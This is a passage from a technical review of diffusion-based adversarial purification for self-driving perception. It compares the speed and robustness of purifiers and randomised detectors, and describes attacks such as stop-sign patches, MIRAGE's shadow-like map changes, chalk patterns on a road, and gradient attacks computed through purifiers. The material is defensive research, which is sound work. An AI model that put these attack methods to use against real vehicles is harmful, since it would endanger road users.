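### Fewer steps, smaller images and smaller regions

Repeated passes through the diffusion network take up most of a purifier's running time. Lei, Yam and colleagues (2024), in *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation*, measured about 11 seconds for DiffPure on an ImageNet photograph, using a graphics card they list as an NVIDIA F40. At 150 passes, that is about 73 milliseconds per pass. Even one pass would take more than twice the time between two camera frames, so a developer has to make each pass faster as well as reduce the number of passes.

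Reducing the number of steps can cause little additional loss of accuracy. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested the purifier from *Divide and Conquer* with its original 200 steps and with only four, on a model that answers questions about photographs containing text. Purifying one copy took 63.7 seconds with 200 steps and 1.4 seconds with four. When the results of four copies were averaged, accuracy on clean images fell by about 11 percentage points in both cases. With four steps, a vote over 20 copies reduced the loss to 4 points, but purifying 20 copies takes 28 seconds.

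Shrinking the image also saves time, but it reduced accuracy much more in the same tests. Reducing the input to 256 by 256 pixels lowered accuracy on the text questions by 35.7 points. On pictures of web shops, where the model had to pick a product, shrinking cut the time per copy from 1.05 to 0.29 seconds but raised the accuracy loss from 3 to 16.5 points. These weren't driving images, but a distant speed-limit sign is also small text in a large picture.

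A car could instead purify only suspicious regions, though this saves time only if they can be found quickly. DisPatch regenerates the whole image before selecting which pixels to replace, so it saves no time. DIFFender uses six quick estimates to look for a patch, and can skip the slow repainting if it finds none. Purifying only the crops in which a detector has already found a sign would be faster still. This could help against an attack that makes a classifier misclassify the sign, but not against a hiding attack, because the detector would miss the sign and produce no crop.

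### Purifiers with a single step

Since 2024, several purifiers have replaced the long denoising run with one pass through a consistency model. This is a network that learns to jump from any noise level directly to a clean image. During training, the original diffusion model moves a noisy latent $u_t$ a short way back, to a less noisy version $\hat u_s$. The new network $f_\theta$ then has to give the same answer for both:

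$$f_\theta(u_t,t)\approx f_\theta(\hat u_s,s),\qquad s<t .$$

When almost no noise is left, the network has to return its input nearly unchanged. Because its outputs at different noise levels must agree, training extends this correct answer to higher and higher noise levels. Researchers call this distillation because a fast model learns from a slow one.

Lei and colleagues distilled Stable Diffusion in this way for OSCP (One Step Control Purification). They added an attack $\delta$ to the Gaussian noise $z$ in the training data, so that the network learns to remove both:

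$$u_t^*=\sqrt{a_t}\,u+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,(z+\delta).$$

Because $\delta$ was computed against a particular classifier, ResNet-50, OSCP is less independent of specific attacks than DiffPure. A single large step also tends to blur the image. To prevent this, OSCP guides the diffusion model with an outline of the input drawn by a simple edge detector.

OSCP took 0.1 seconds for an ImageNet photograph and 0.5 seconds for a portrait of 1024 by 1024 pixels. A full camera frame has twice as many pixels as the portrait, so it would probably take about a second. OSCP is a hundred times faster than DiffPure on the same card, but still far too slow to process full frames at 30 a second.

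OSCP's reported accuracy under attack also needs care, because the attacker almost certainly knew only the classifier and not the purifier. With OSCP, ResNet-50 correctly labelled 77.6% of clean images and 74.2% of images attacked with AutoAttack. The same comparison gives DiffPure 73.0% under attack, but DiffPure scored only 40.9% when Nie and colleagues' attack took the purifier into account.

*DBLP* (Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah, 2025) reports a time of about 0.2 seconds for its distilled purifier, compared with 0.8 seconds for OSCP and 53 seconds for DiffPure. It doesn't name the hardware, but OSCP and DiffPure ran five to eight times faster in Lei and colleagues' tests. On the faster card used in those tests, DBLP might therefore take 25 to 40 milliseconds. That would be close to the frame interval, but only for a single small photograph.

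DBLP's training multiplies the attack by a factor that is supposed to bridge attacked and clean images:

$$\tilde u_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,u+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,z+\frac{a_T(1-a_t)}{\sqrt{a_t}(1-a_T)}\,\delta ,$$

where $T$ is the last step. With Stable Diffusion's usual noise schedule, the factor never exceeds 0.07 and is about 0.001 at step 200. The attack thus almost disappears from the training data, which makes it hard to explain why this change raised robust accuracy from 73.5% to 75.6%. Ordinary distillation already provided most of the benefit.

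*FlowPure* (2025) also moves away from the long denoising run by learning a direct, deterministic path from attacked images to clean ones. It doesn't have to add noise, but it includes a random variant for unknown or adaptive attacks.

### LightPure on an embedded board

Khalili, Bright and colleagues (2024) designed *LightPure*, a purifier for small on-board computers. It adds noise to an image once, then removes it in one pass through a generator, a network that produces images. They trained the generator together with a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish the generator's images from real ones.

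Their first version added noise once during training as well, and the generator mostly learned to copy its input. That is good for clean images but leaves an attack in place, and robustness was less than half as high. The final version adds noise in two stages:

$$x_1=\sqrt{1-\beta_1}\,x+\sqrt{\beta_1}\,z_1,\qquad x_2=\sqrt{1-\beta_2}\,x_1+\sqrt{\beta_2}\,z_2,$$

with $\beta_1=0.0167$ and $\beta_2=0.0331$. The generator receives $x_2$ and produces a clean image. The training procedure adds some noise back to get $x_1'$, and the discriminator has to distinguish this from the real $x_1$, with $x_2$ as a reference. The generator therefore learns to start from an image that was already disturbed, much like an attacked image from the camera. Its loss is

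$$-\log D(x_1',x_2)+3\,\big(1-\text{SSIM}(x_1,x_1')\big),$$

where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate that the image is real. The SSIM term rewards structural similarity and raised robust accuracy by 5% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs.

LightPure's generator has 45.6 million weights and takes up 174 megabytes. Khalili and colleagues ran it on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA board with 8 gigabytes of memory. They report a latency of about 200 milliseconds, compared with about 300 for a latent diffusion model. LightPure was up to ten times as fast as DiffPure and more than twice as fast as an older purifier that used a generator without diffusion.

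But the images were tiny. The traffic sign images were 32 by 32 pixels, and the largest images were 64 by 64. A camera frame has 2,000 times as many pixels as a sign image. Processing time wouldn't rise by the same factor, since a tiny image leaves much of the graphics processor idle, but LightPure already takes six times the frame interval. That is too slow for real-time use with a camera running at 30 frames per second, although the LightPure paper describes it as real-time performance.

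LightPure lowered accuracy on clean images by about 4% on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on the traffic signs. Its robust accuracy averaged more than 80% against an attacker who used substitutes for the classifier and purifier. Khalili and colleagues also tested white-box attacks with exact gradients through both networks, averaged over 20 random draws. LightPure again did better than DiffPure, though CIFAR-10 was much harder to defend than the traffic signs. However, the researchers ran DiffPure with 10 to 30 steps, while its original CIFAR-10 setting uses 100. LightPure also has to be retrained for each dataset, with a new search for suitable noise levels.

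### Whether a shorter purifier is easier to attack

To compute a gradient through a purifier, an attacker has to work backwards through every pass of the network, and normally has to keep the intermediate values of all the passes in memory. This takes much less computation and memory with a one-step purifier. Suppose an attack uses 100 PGD iterations with 20 random draws per iteration, and a forward and backward pass together take three times as long as a forward pass. At the speeds Lei and colleagues measured, attacking one image would take about 10 minutes against OSCP and 18 hours against DiffPure.

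A slow purifier does little to hinder an attacker, who can compute a patch once on rented hardware, while the car has to run the purifier on every frame. The difficulty of attacking DiffPure also made it look safer than it was. Khalili and colleagues point out that the memory-saving gradient method that DiffPure's original evaluation used is sensitive to numerical errors and overestimates robustness.

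It is less clear whether fewer steps weaken the defence. Lee and Kim found that more denoising steps generally helped. LightPure's results suggest the opposite, but they come from tiny images and a shortened DiffPure. Lei and colleagues tested OSCP against Diff-PGD, an attack that uses a diffusion model to find changes likely to survive purification. At 8/255, ResNet-50's accuracy was 59.0% with OSCP and 53.8% with DiffPure. Huang and colleagues report 63.0% for DBLP. With a transformer-based classifier, accuracy was 34.1% with OSCP, 16.6% with DiffPure and 38.2% with DBLP.

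These tests don't seem to use the gradients of OSCP or DBLP themselves, although a one-step purifier makes its gradients easy to use. Lei and colleagues also argue that OSCP is deterministic, so an attack doesn't have to average over random draws. But OSCP adds random noise to each image before its single step, and they fixed the random seed in their experiments. If a car drew new noise for each frame, an attacker would want to average over those draws. A purifier with fewer steps clearly takes less computation to attack, but the evidence doesn't show whether it is also easier to defeat.

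### Changing the detector for every frame

AdROD protects a detector without diffusion. Wu and colleagues use a hypernetwork, a network that produces weights for another network, to generate new versions of the detector from random numbers. For a layer with weights $\Theta$, the new weights are

$$\Theta'=\Theta+BA ,$$

where $B$ has four columns and $A$ has four rows. This takes about 10 million values in the hypernetwork, compared with 635 million if it had to produce complete weights for the small YOLO detector. Each new detector also receives its own version of the image, with the pixels shuffled inside blocks of 4 by 4. Wu and colleagues trained the system on clean images only and rewarded differences between the detectors, so that a patch that fools one is less likely to fool the others.

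AdROD-I runs ten new detectors on each frame and combines their results with those of the original. It keeps confident detections and uncertain ones on which the detectors disagree strongly, since disagreement often indicates an attacked object. AdROD-II normally runs only the original detector and a tracker. If a tracked object suddenly disappears and stays missing for three frames, AdROD-II generates new detectors one at a time until one finds it.

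The table compares the times and gives distances for a car at 100 km/h. The LightPure and AdROD figures include the classifier or detector.

| Method | Image | Hardware | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| DiffPure | ImageNet photo | "F40" | 11 s | 306 m |
| DisPatch | 512 × 512 | A100 | 0.32 s | 8.9 m |
| OSCP | ImageNet photo | "F40" | 0.1 s | 2.8 m |
| OSCP | 1024 × 1024 | "F40" | 0.5 s | 13.9 m |
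| DBLP | ImageNet photo | not named | 0.2 s | 5.6 m |
| LightPure | 32 × 32 to 64 × 64 | Jetson Orin Nano | 0.2 s | 5.6 m |
| AdROD-I | 640 × 640 | Jetson AGX Xavier | 0.185 s | 5.1 m |
| AdROD-II, no attack | 640 × 640 | Jetson AGX Xavier | 0.015 s | 0.4 m |
| AdROD-II, under attack | 640 × 640 | Jetson AGX Xavier | 0.072 s | 2.0 m |

Without an attack, AdROD-II processes 68.7 frames a second, enough for two cameras on one board. Under attack it averages 13.9 frames a second, which meets the 100-millisecond deadline but requires skipping more than half the frames from a 30-frame-a-second camera.

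Wu and colleagues printed a patch from SysAdv, a stop-sign attack that Wang, Luo and colleagues had designed around braking distances, and drove towards it from 20 metres away. Between 8 and 4 metres, the patch hid the sign from the undefended detector in every frame. Its average success rate over the approach was 2.5% with the AdROD-I defence and 5.8% with AdROD-II. In recordings from another vehicle, whose camera made the sign look smaller, the attacks succeeded in 22% to 35% of frames with AdROD, compared with 72% to 76% without it. On clean images, AdROD-I lowered the detector's mAP@0.5 from 0.562 to 0.541.

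In the adaptive tests, the attacker knew everything about AdROD-I except the random numbers it would draw while driving. This is fair because someone who prints a patch can't know those numbers in advance. The attacker optimised the patch on the original detector and several generated ones at once. The success rate on digitally altered stop signs rose from 19.5% to at most 25.7%. Adding a term to reduce disagreement between the detectors didn't improve the attack.

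The strongest attack used only two generated detectors. With ten, the success rate fell to 15.3%, below that of the ordinary patch. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the variety of detectors makes the attack harder. But averaging over more detectors should better approximate what the patch will face, so the attack may have needed more or better optimisation. Wu and colleagues didn't run a comparable test on AdROD-II. AdROD-II reacts only to objects it has already tracked, so an attacker could try to keep the sign hidden from the moment it comes into view. Neither version defends against creating attacks.

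In closed-loop simulation at 20 to 40 km/h, AdROD-I never missed the attacked stop sign, and AdROD-II rarely missed it, and only at 40 km/h. Wu and colleagues then reduced the perception rate from 20 frames a second to as few as five. With either version, the car still stopped almost every time at up to 30 km/h, but at 40 km/h AdROD-II missed more signs because it had too few frames to establish a track. Wu and colleagues didn't test motorway speeds. At 100 km/h, a car that processes five frames a second travels 5.6 metres between frames.

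## Tests of purification on driving models

In May 2025, Chen and colleagues at Louisiana State University tested purification on OpenPilot's Supercombo network, which estimates the distance to the car ahead, and on a YOLOv8 detector that looks only for stop signs. Their purifier was DiffPIR, a general method for restoring damaged photographs with a ready-made diffusion model. They compared it with simple image filters and with retraining the networks. DiffPIR is too slow for a car, but testing it can still show how much of a driving network's performance purification could restore.

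### How DiffPIR restores an image

DiffPIR denoises an image in stages, much like DDIM, but at each stage it also checks the result against the camera image. It does this by alternating between two steps. In the first, the diffusion model takes the noisy image $x_t$ and estimates the clean image, $\hat x_0$. This estimate looks natural but may have drifted away from the real scene. The second step therefore looks for a compromise between the estimate and the camera image $y$:

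$$\tilde x_0=\arg\min_x\;\|y-H(x)\|^2+\rho_t\,\|x-\hat x_0\|^2 .$$

The function $H$ describes the damage, such as a known blur. The first term is small if $x$ would look like $y$ after suffering the same damage, the second is small if $x$ stays close to the estimate, and $\rho_t$ sets the balance. DiffPIR then adds noise back at the next lower level and starts again:

$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{a_{t-1}}\;\tilde x_0+\sqrt{1-a_{t-1}}\,\big(\sqrt{1-\zeta}\;\hat z+\sqrt{\zeta}\;z'\big).$$

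Here $\zeta$ sets the mix of predicted noise $\hat z$ and fresh noise $z'$.

With an adversarial attack, nobody knows $H$ in advance. If $H$ simply leaves the image unchanged, as in ordinary denoising, the compromise is a weighted average:

$$\tilde x_0=\frac{y+\rho_t\,\hat x_0}{1+\rho_t}.$$

But $y$ still contains the attack. At $\rho_t=1$, that stage restores half of the attack even if the diffusion model has just removed all of it, and at $\rho_t=9$ it restores a tenth. GDMP's guidance had the same weakness, which made GDMP much less robust when Lee and Kim attacked it. Chen and colleagues don't specify $H$, $\rho_t$ or their attack budget, so it is hard to say how much this affected their results.

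### Distance to the car ahead

For the distance test, the team took recorded drives from the Comma2k19 dataset and altered the area around the car ahead in each frame. They then compared the network's distance estimate for each altered frame with its estimate for the original. The errors therefore measure how far an attack shifted the output and don't measure the network's original accuracy.

The table gives the average error in metres after Gaussian noise, which is almost harmless in this test, and after Auto-PGD, the strongest attack. A positive error means the network overestimates the distance to the car ahead. Randomisation resizes or pads the image at random, or adds noise to it. "Mixed training" means retraining the network on examples of all four kinds of disturbance.

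| Defence | Disturbance | 0–20 m | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | Gaussian noise | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| None | Auto-PGD | 34.45 | 8.43 | 8.11 | 8.49 |
| Median filter | Gaussian noise | −0.02 | −0.12 | −0.89 | −1.89 |
| Median filter | Auto-PGD | 25.57 | 6.65 | 1.37 | 2.20 |
| Randomisation | Gaussian noise | 4.51 | −0.21 | −11.44 | −24.18 |
| Randomisation | Auto-PGD | 5.04 | −0.20 | −11.56 | −21.25 |
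| Mixed training | Gaussian noise | 0.25 | 0.02 | −0.02 | −43.04 |
| Mixed training | Auto-PGD | 5.84 | 2.91 | 3.42 | 1.47 |
| DiffPIR | Gaussian noise | −1.06 | −1.33 | −4.32 | −5.27 |
| DiffPIR | Auto-PGD | 4.98 | −1.05 | −3.90 | −3.77 |

Within 20 metres, DiffPIR, randomisation and mixed training seem to work about equally well against Auto-PGD, but randomisation's result is misleading because most of its error must come from the randomisation itself. The error at this range was between 4.5 and 5.0 metres under every disturbance, including Gaussian noise, which has almost no effect by itself. Resizing and padding change a car's apparent size and position, which a network can use to judge distance. At 60 to 80 metres, randomisation made cars seem more than 20 metres too close.

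DiffPIR has a milder version of this problem. Beyond 20 metres, its errors were similar across attacks and largest after Gaussian noise, which is nearly harmless on its own. Chen and colleagues suggest that the restoration introduces subtle distortions or overcorrects. They report no results for DiffPIR on unaltered frames, so the Gaussian noise figures are the best available guide to how it would perform in normal driving.

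At close range, DiffPIR removed only part of the attacks' effect. Its average error within 20 metres was 6.60 metres after FGSM and 8.42 metres after CAP-Attack. If DiffPIR always shifts close-range estimates by about −1 metre, as it did after Gaussian noise, then roughly 18% of Auto-PGD's original effect remained, 32% of CAP-Attack's and 42% of FGSM's. Mixed training did better than DiffPIR against both FGSM (4.17 metres) and CAP-Attack (4.89 metres), and it adds no delay while driving. DiffPIR did better only against Auto-PGD, where it produced the often-quoted fall in error from 34.45 to 4.98 metres.

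Mixed training produced one alarming result. After Gaussian noise, the average error at 60 to 80 metres was −43 metres. Chen and colleagues attribute this to training that favours short distances, but the same network was off by only 0.16 to 1.47 metres at that range under the three real attacks. A few wildly wrong frames or a mistake in the table seems at least as likely an explanation.

Opposite errors can also cancel out in all these averages. If a car seems 10 metres too far away in one frame and 10 metres too close in the next, the average error is zero, although the distance given to a cruise control system would jump by 20 metres. The average absolute error, or the share of frames with errors of more than 5 metres, would be much more informative.

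Distance estimates that are too short aren't always safe. They can make the car brake early, but because DiffPIR's error grows with distance, they can also make a car ahead seem to approach more slowly than it does. If the Auto-PGD errors are typical of cars at 50 and 30 metres, a car at 50 metres appears at 46.1 metres and a car at 30 metres appears at about 29. When the real gap shrinks by 20 metres, the estimated gap shrinks by only about 17. Software that calculates closing speed from successive distances would underestimate it by 14% and, at 30 metres, overestimate the time to collision by about 13%. The emergency braking rule that Chen, Xiao and colleagues used on OpenPilot depends on this time.

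### Stop signs

DiffPIR did much better on stop signs. The table gives mAP@0.5 before the slash and recall after it, both in per cent. The team applied the RP2 stickers digitally.

| Disturbance | No defence | Median filter | Mixed training | DiffPIR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gaussian noise | 70.5 / 63.1 | 94.6 / 89.9 | 90.6 / 96.7 | 99.5 / 98.0 |
| FGSM | 72.7 / 61.0 | 85.5 / 75.0 | 88.6 / 95.2 | 97.8 / 94.0 |
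| Auto-PGD | 95.1 / 89.3 | 98.8 / 94.8 | 87.9 / 97.6 | 99.5 / 99.3 |
| RP2 | 89.0 / 83.8 | 89.5 / 83.6 | 82.0 / 89.0 | 93.7 / 90.0 |

DiffPIR reduced the share of signs the detector missed after FGSM from 39% to 6%. Contrastive learning, which trains a network to produce similar internal features for different versions of the same image, helped far less. It raised mAP@0.5 under FGSM to between 76% and 80%.

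DiffPIR scores far higher than mixed training on mAP@0.5, but their recall differs by no more than about two percentage points under any disturbance, and mixed training is slightly ahead under FGSM. The mAP figures for mixed training are hard to believe. Under Auto-PGD, the retrained detector found 97.6% of the signs, and 99.1% of its detections were correct. A detector that good should have an average precision well above 90%, but the study gives 87.9%. Perhaps the mAP column used a stricter requirement for how closely a box must fit. Recall is therefore the safer comparison, and it doesn't show a clear winner.

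Most of these attacks were also poor tests of a purifier. Auto-PGD did even less harm than random noise, so it was far from the worst possible attack. DiffPIR's largest gain, 29 points, came against Gaussian noise, which a diffusion model learns to remove. Its smallest gain was against Auto-PGD, where there was little to repair. RP2 was the hardest attack for DiffPIR, with one sign in ten still undetected, perhaps because a sticker has clear edges and solid areas that a denoiser tends to keep.

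The attackers also did not know about the defence. Chen and colleagues describe attacks on the two networks but none computed through DiffPIR. The test of mixed training was equally easy, because the retrained networks faced stored examples instead of new attacks computed against them. The retraining also used stored examples, unlike standard adversarial training.

DiffPIR's main advantage over retraining is that it doesn't require anyone to predict the attack. A detector retrained only on RP2 examples had an mAP@0.5 of 40.8% under FGSM, far worse than the original detector. Chen and colleagues still recommend adversarial training as more practical, mainly because DiffPIR is slow. The median filter takes about 20 milliseconds and achieved most of DiffPIR's improvement on Gaussian noise.

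### Changes that look like part of the scene

A shadow across the road can also cause a network to miss the road's edge, and a purifier is unlikely to remove a shadow. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* presented a map attack based on this idea, MIRAGE, in May 2026. It targets MapTR, a network that turns images from six cameras into a map of lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings. MIRAGE either hides real boundaries or makes MapTR add false ones.

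MIRAGE compresses each camera image into a latent and adds a small change $\delta$ there, rather than to the pixels. It then partly noises the result and denoises it with a diffusion model trained on driving scenes. The model also receives the true road layout, which makes it less likely to draw a different road. A decoder turns the result back into camera images, MapTR processes them, and the attack computes how to change $\delta$ to make MapTR's map worse. It repeats this 30 times. An extra loss term, based on a network that compares images with text, steers the changes towards descriptions such as "a wet road surface".

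The finished image has therefore already been through a process very similar to DiffPure. That process may already have removed any part of the change that a diffusion model would readily remove, and the search continued until what remained still misled MapTR.

A rough calculation shows why a purifier would keep a shadow. Suppose a shadow covers 100 by 20 pixels and darkens each colour by 10% of the brightness range. At DiffPure's ImageNet setting of $t^*=0.15$, its signal-to-noise ratio, calculated in the same way as for the pedestrian and the perturbation earlier, is

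$$\frac{0.89\times0.2\times\sqrt{6{,}000}}{0.46}\approx 30 .$$

Whether a denoiser removes the shadow depends on how probable the road is with and without it, given the noisy image. The noisy image is about $e^{30^2/2}=e^{450}$ times more likely if the shadow is present. The diffusion model would remove the shadow only if its prior probability for the road without it were higher by an even larger factor, which it isn't, because shadows are common in the training images. The model can still remove an ordinary pixel attack, whose pattern is unlike anything in a photograph.

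MIRAGE compared three defences on 100 scenes for each goal: JPEG compression, which discards fine detail; a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood; and DiffPure. The table gives the average number of boundaries that MapTR detected per scene. PGD changed pixels by up to 0.1 of the brightness range, about three times the common budget of 8/255, and AdvPatch placed patches beside the road.

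| Attack | Clean | Attacked | JPEG | Median filter | DiffPure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hiding: PGD | 8.14 | 2.28 | 5.45 | 7.01 | 6.99 |
| Hiding: AdvPatch | 8.14 | 6.58 | 7.61 | 7.93 | 7.89 |
| Hiding: MIRAGE | 8.14 | 3.44 | 4.35 | 5.12 | 4.97 |
| Creating: AdvPatch | 8.97 | 8.91 | 8.97 | 8.94 | 8.96 |
| Creating: MIRAGE | 8.97 | 10.89 | 10.76 | 10.29 | 9.42 |

DiffPure restored 80% of the boundaries that PGD had hidden but only 33% of those that MIRAGE had hidden, which supports the argument that scene-like changes survive purification. The median filter did slightly better than DiffPure against all three hiding attacks, using a tiny fraction of the computation.

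MIRAGE added almost two false boundaries per scene, but DiffPure removed about three quarters of the increase, far more than either of the other defences. The table only counts detections and doesn't check whether they are correct, so DiffPure might have achieved this by erasing real boundaries as well. The AdvPatch results make that less likely, because those images were practically harmless and MapTR still found 8.96 boundaries in them after DiffPure. Shadows that hide a boundary may be more ordinary than patterns that imitate one, so the diffusion model may be more likely to smooth away the patterns.

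MIRAGE's success against DiffPure is more worrying because the team didn't optimise the attack against any of the defences. An attacker who did could probably get more of the false boundaries to survive purification. However, the team doesn't report DiffPure's noise level, which strongly affects what it removes, and tested only one mapping network with one image generator. Regenerating the images could also account for part of the drop in detections, because MIRAGE hid 45% of the boundaries in a three-scene test even when the latent change was very small.

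The team also passed the maps to a simple route planner. When the attacks hid boundaries, the planned path crossed a real boundary in 52% of scenes for MIRAGE and 55% for PGD. The claim that MIRAGE corrupted 96% of planned paths is much weaker than it sounds, because a path counted as corrupted if its cost rose at all. By that standard, AdvPatch corrupted 87% of paths in the test where it changed the number of boundaries by less than 1%. The published defence results cover only boundary counts, so they don't show whether a purifier would make the planned route safe again.

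Two vision-language models classified 80% and 84% of MIRAGE's images as realistic, compared with 97% and 99% of the original photographs. The team also drew two of the patterns in chalk on a closed road. MapTR failed to detect the centre divider in one case and reported a false pedestrian crossing in the other. This is a useful first test, but it needs a comparison with arbitrary chalk marks, which might cause just as many errors. People can also plainly see a chalk pattern, which makes it a less hidden threat than an ordinary-looking shadow.

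### An attack with flow matching

Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, also start from a model of natural images, but they aim for changes that nobody notices. Flow matching is a relative of diffusion in which a network learns a velocity, the direction and distance from noise to a finished image. If the path is nearly straight, a single step is enough. The attack works out which noise $u_1$ would produce the camera image, then changes both the starting point and the velocity $v$:

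$$u_{\text{adv}}=(u_1+\delta_1)-\big(v(u_1+\delta_1)+\delta_2\big).$$

The attacker chooses $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ to disturb the internal features of the driving network's transformer, especially those from the road area. This requires gradients from the transformer but not from the part of the network that plans the route.

The tests covered Transfuser, which the AD² study had attacked with blur and interference, and SimLingo, which uses a language model to turn camera images into driving actions. In daytime images, the attack succeeded against SimLingo 87% of the time, meaning that the predicted path led to a collision, left the road or strayed too far from its lane. PGD succeeded 95% of the time but altered the images far more visibly. Zeng and colleagues also attacked every tenth frame in a closed-loop simulation on ten routes. SimLingo completed every route when it was not attacked,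 but only 17% of each route on average when it was.

Each attacked frame took almost 7 seconds to compute. The simulator could wait, but a camera at 30 frames a second would have recorded about 200 frames in that time. The attack was also purely digital. Images computed against SimLingo transferred poorly to Transfuser, fooling it in only 13% of cases. Images computed against Transfuser fooled SimLingo in 47% of cases, but all the attacks in the comparison, including simple FGSM, scored between 45% and 51% in that direction. SimLingo may just be sensitive to disturbed images in general.

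Zeng and colleagues write that standard purification defences would easily detect strong pixel attacks such as PGD, but they tested no purifier on any attack. Their own attack might not survive purification, although MIRAGE often did. In the formula of Zeng and colleagues, only $\delta_1$ passes through the flow network, which models natural images. With a single step, $\delta_2$ is a small change added to the finished latent, and the flow network does not prevent it from being an unnatural pattern.

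An attack that is hard to see is also not necessarily hard to remove. MIRAGE can use large shadows and wet patches, which still stand out after DiffPure adds noise. A change too faint for a person to notice may be confined to the fine detail that a diffusion model replaces anyway. Testing whether purification removes these attacks would require running the attacked images through a purifier, ideally in the same closed-loop simulation.

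### Blur, occlusion and distortion

DiffPure assumes, in effect, that an attack is something added to the image. A blurred sign doesn't fit this description, because the attack has mixed neighbouring pixels together, and removing a little noise won't separate them again. Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, therefore model how the damage came about. They assume that the attacked image is $f(x,p)$, where $x$ is the unknown clean image, $f$ is a type of damage and $p$ describes its details, such as the exact form of a blur. They then search for both unknowns together:

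$$\min_{x,p}\;\mathbb E\,\|D_\theta(x+\sigma z)-x\|^2+\lambda_1\,\phi(p)+\lambda_2\,\|x_{\text{adv}}-f(x,p)\|^2 .$$

The first term measures how well a diffusion model $D_\theta$ restores the candidate image after noise is added, which it does best if the candidate looks natural. The second penalises extreme damage. The third requires the candidate to match the attacked image $x_{\text{adv}}$ once the assumed damage is applied. The search starts from the attacked image with no damage and usually adjusts $x$ and $p$ in turn 500 times.

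This resembles DiffPIR's compromise between a natural image and the camera image, except that DiffPIR must be given the damage in advance, while NAPPure needs only its general type. A second version, NAPPure-joint, combines all four types of damage in the test and learns how much of each to apply.

The table shows robust accuracy on German traffic signs in images of 32 by 32 pixels. The patch covered 7 by 7 pixels in the centre, and the distortion moved pixels by up to 1.2 positions.

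| Defence | Blur | Patch | Distortion | Added perturbation, 24/255 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 57.4% | 13.7% | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| Adversarial training | 61.7% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 47.9% |
| DiffPure | 61.5% | 46.3% | 21.9% | 60.7% |
| NAPPure | 86.9% | 74.2% | 51.4% | 83.2% |
| NAPPure-joint | 76.2% | 57.2% | 37.4% | 66.4% |

Across blur, patch and distortion attacks, NAPPure averaged 70.8% and DiffPure 43.2%. The comparison favours NAPPure because it was given the type of attack in advance, while DiffPure used the same settings throughout. That information wouldn't be available in a car, so NAPPure-joint's average of 57% is more relevant. Against attacks that combined all four types, NAPPure-joint had the highest score, 54.5%, compared with 30.0% for DiffPure.

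Nan and colleagues call their attacks white-box for each defence, but the objective they give includes only the damage and the classifier, not the purifier. It is therefore unclear whether they designed the attacks to account for NAPPure. If they didn't, these accuracies could fall considerably under attacks that do.

On the larger images of ImageNet, NAPPure's advantage over DiffPure against blur nearly disappeared. Its robust accuracy under blur was 21.5%, compared with 20.8% for DiffPure and 11.3% with no defence. Its lead was clearer under distortion, at 21.5% compared with 7.8%. The blur result is discouraging for driving, since constant blur was the disturbance that stopped Transfuser almost completely in the AD² simulations. NAPPure also assumes one blur pattern for the whole image, but a shaking camera can blur different parts of a frame differently. Its blur defence works only if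 the real pattern is no larger than the one it assumes.

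## Attacks computed through the purifier

In most of the driving tests, the attackers ignored the purifier, but researchers working on image classifiers have attacked the purifier and the classifier together. Nie and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, while later studies reported 17% to 47%. Better gradients account for part of the drop. Much of the remaining spread comes from different rules for deciding when an attack on a randomised defence has succeeded.

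### Why the gradient is hard to compute

PGD needs the gradient of the classifier's loss $L$ with respect to the pixels of the attacked image $x$. With a purifier in front of the classifier, the gradient has to pass back through every denoising step. If the purifier noises the image to $x_K$ and then denoises it in $K$ steps to the purified image $x_0$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L=\sqrt{a}\;J_K^\top\cdots J_2^\top J_1^\top\,\nabla_{x_0}L .$$

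The matrix $J_k$ describes how the result of step $k$ responds to small changes in its input, and $\sqrt a$ is the weight of the image after noising.

Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, explain why this product causes trouble. (This is not the Kang team behind DIFFender.) DiffPure runs a network with tens of layers a hundred times or more, so the gradient must pass through thousands of layers. If each of 100 steps shrinks the gradient by 10%, only 0.003% of it remains. If each step enlarges it by 10%, it grows almost 14,000-fold. Storing the intermediate values of all these layers also quickly fills a graphics card's memory. The purifier draws new noise each time, so a change that fools the classifier in one run may fail in the next.

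### Approximate and exact gradients

The crudest solution is BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), which DIFFender's adaptive test also used. The attacker commonly assumes that the purifier returns its input unchanged, which removes all the matrices from the formula and leaves $\nabla_x L\approx\nabla_{x_0}L$.

This approximation works reasonably well for a light blur, whose output is close to its input. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that diffusion purifiers make much larger, structured changes even to clean images. The approximation therefore gives the attacker the wrong gradient. On CIFAR-10, Du and colleagues found that the classifier behind DiffPure still got 80.4% of the attacked images right under BPDA, compared with 43.5% under PGD with exact gradients.

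Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method for their original tests. It treats denoising as a differential equation, $dx/dt=h(x,t)$ in the deterministic case, and computes the gradient $g=\nabla_{x(t)}L$ by solving a second equation in the opposite direction:

$$\frac{dg}{dt}=-\Big(\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top} g .$$

The method needs little memory because it recalculates the intermediate images. In theory the gradient is exact, but small numerical errors can build up.

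Lee and Kim used SODEF, a defence that doesn't use diffusion, to show how misleading attacks with adjoint gradients can be. The classifier's robust accuracy was 53.7% without SODEF. SODEF seemed to raise this to 57.8% under an attack with adjoint gradients, but accuracy was 49.3% under an attack with directly computed gradients, so the defence had made the classifier slightly less robust.

Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure using surrogate gradients. The attacker's copy of the purifier removes the same amount of noise as the real one but in far fewer steps, so its gradient fits in memory. The attacker then tests the finished image on the full purifier. DiffPure's robust accuracy under PGD was 46.8% with this method, compared with 74.4% with the adjoint method.

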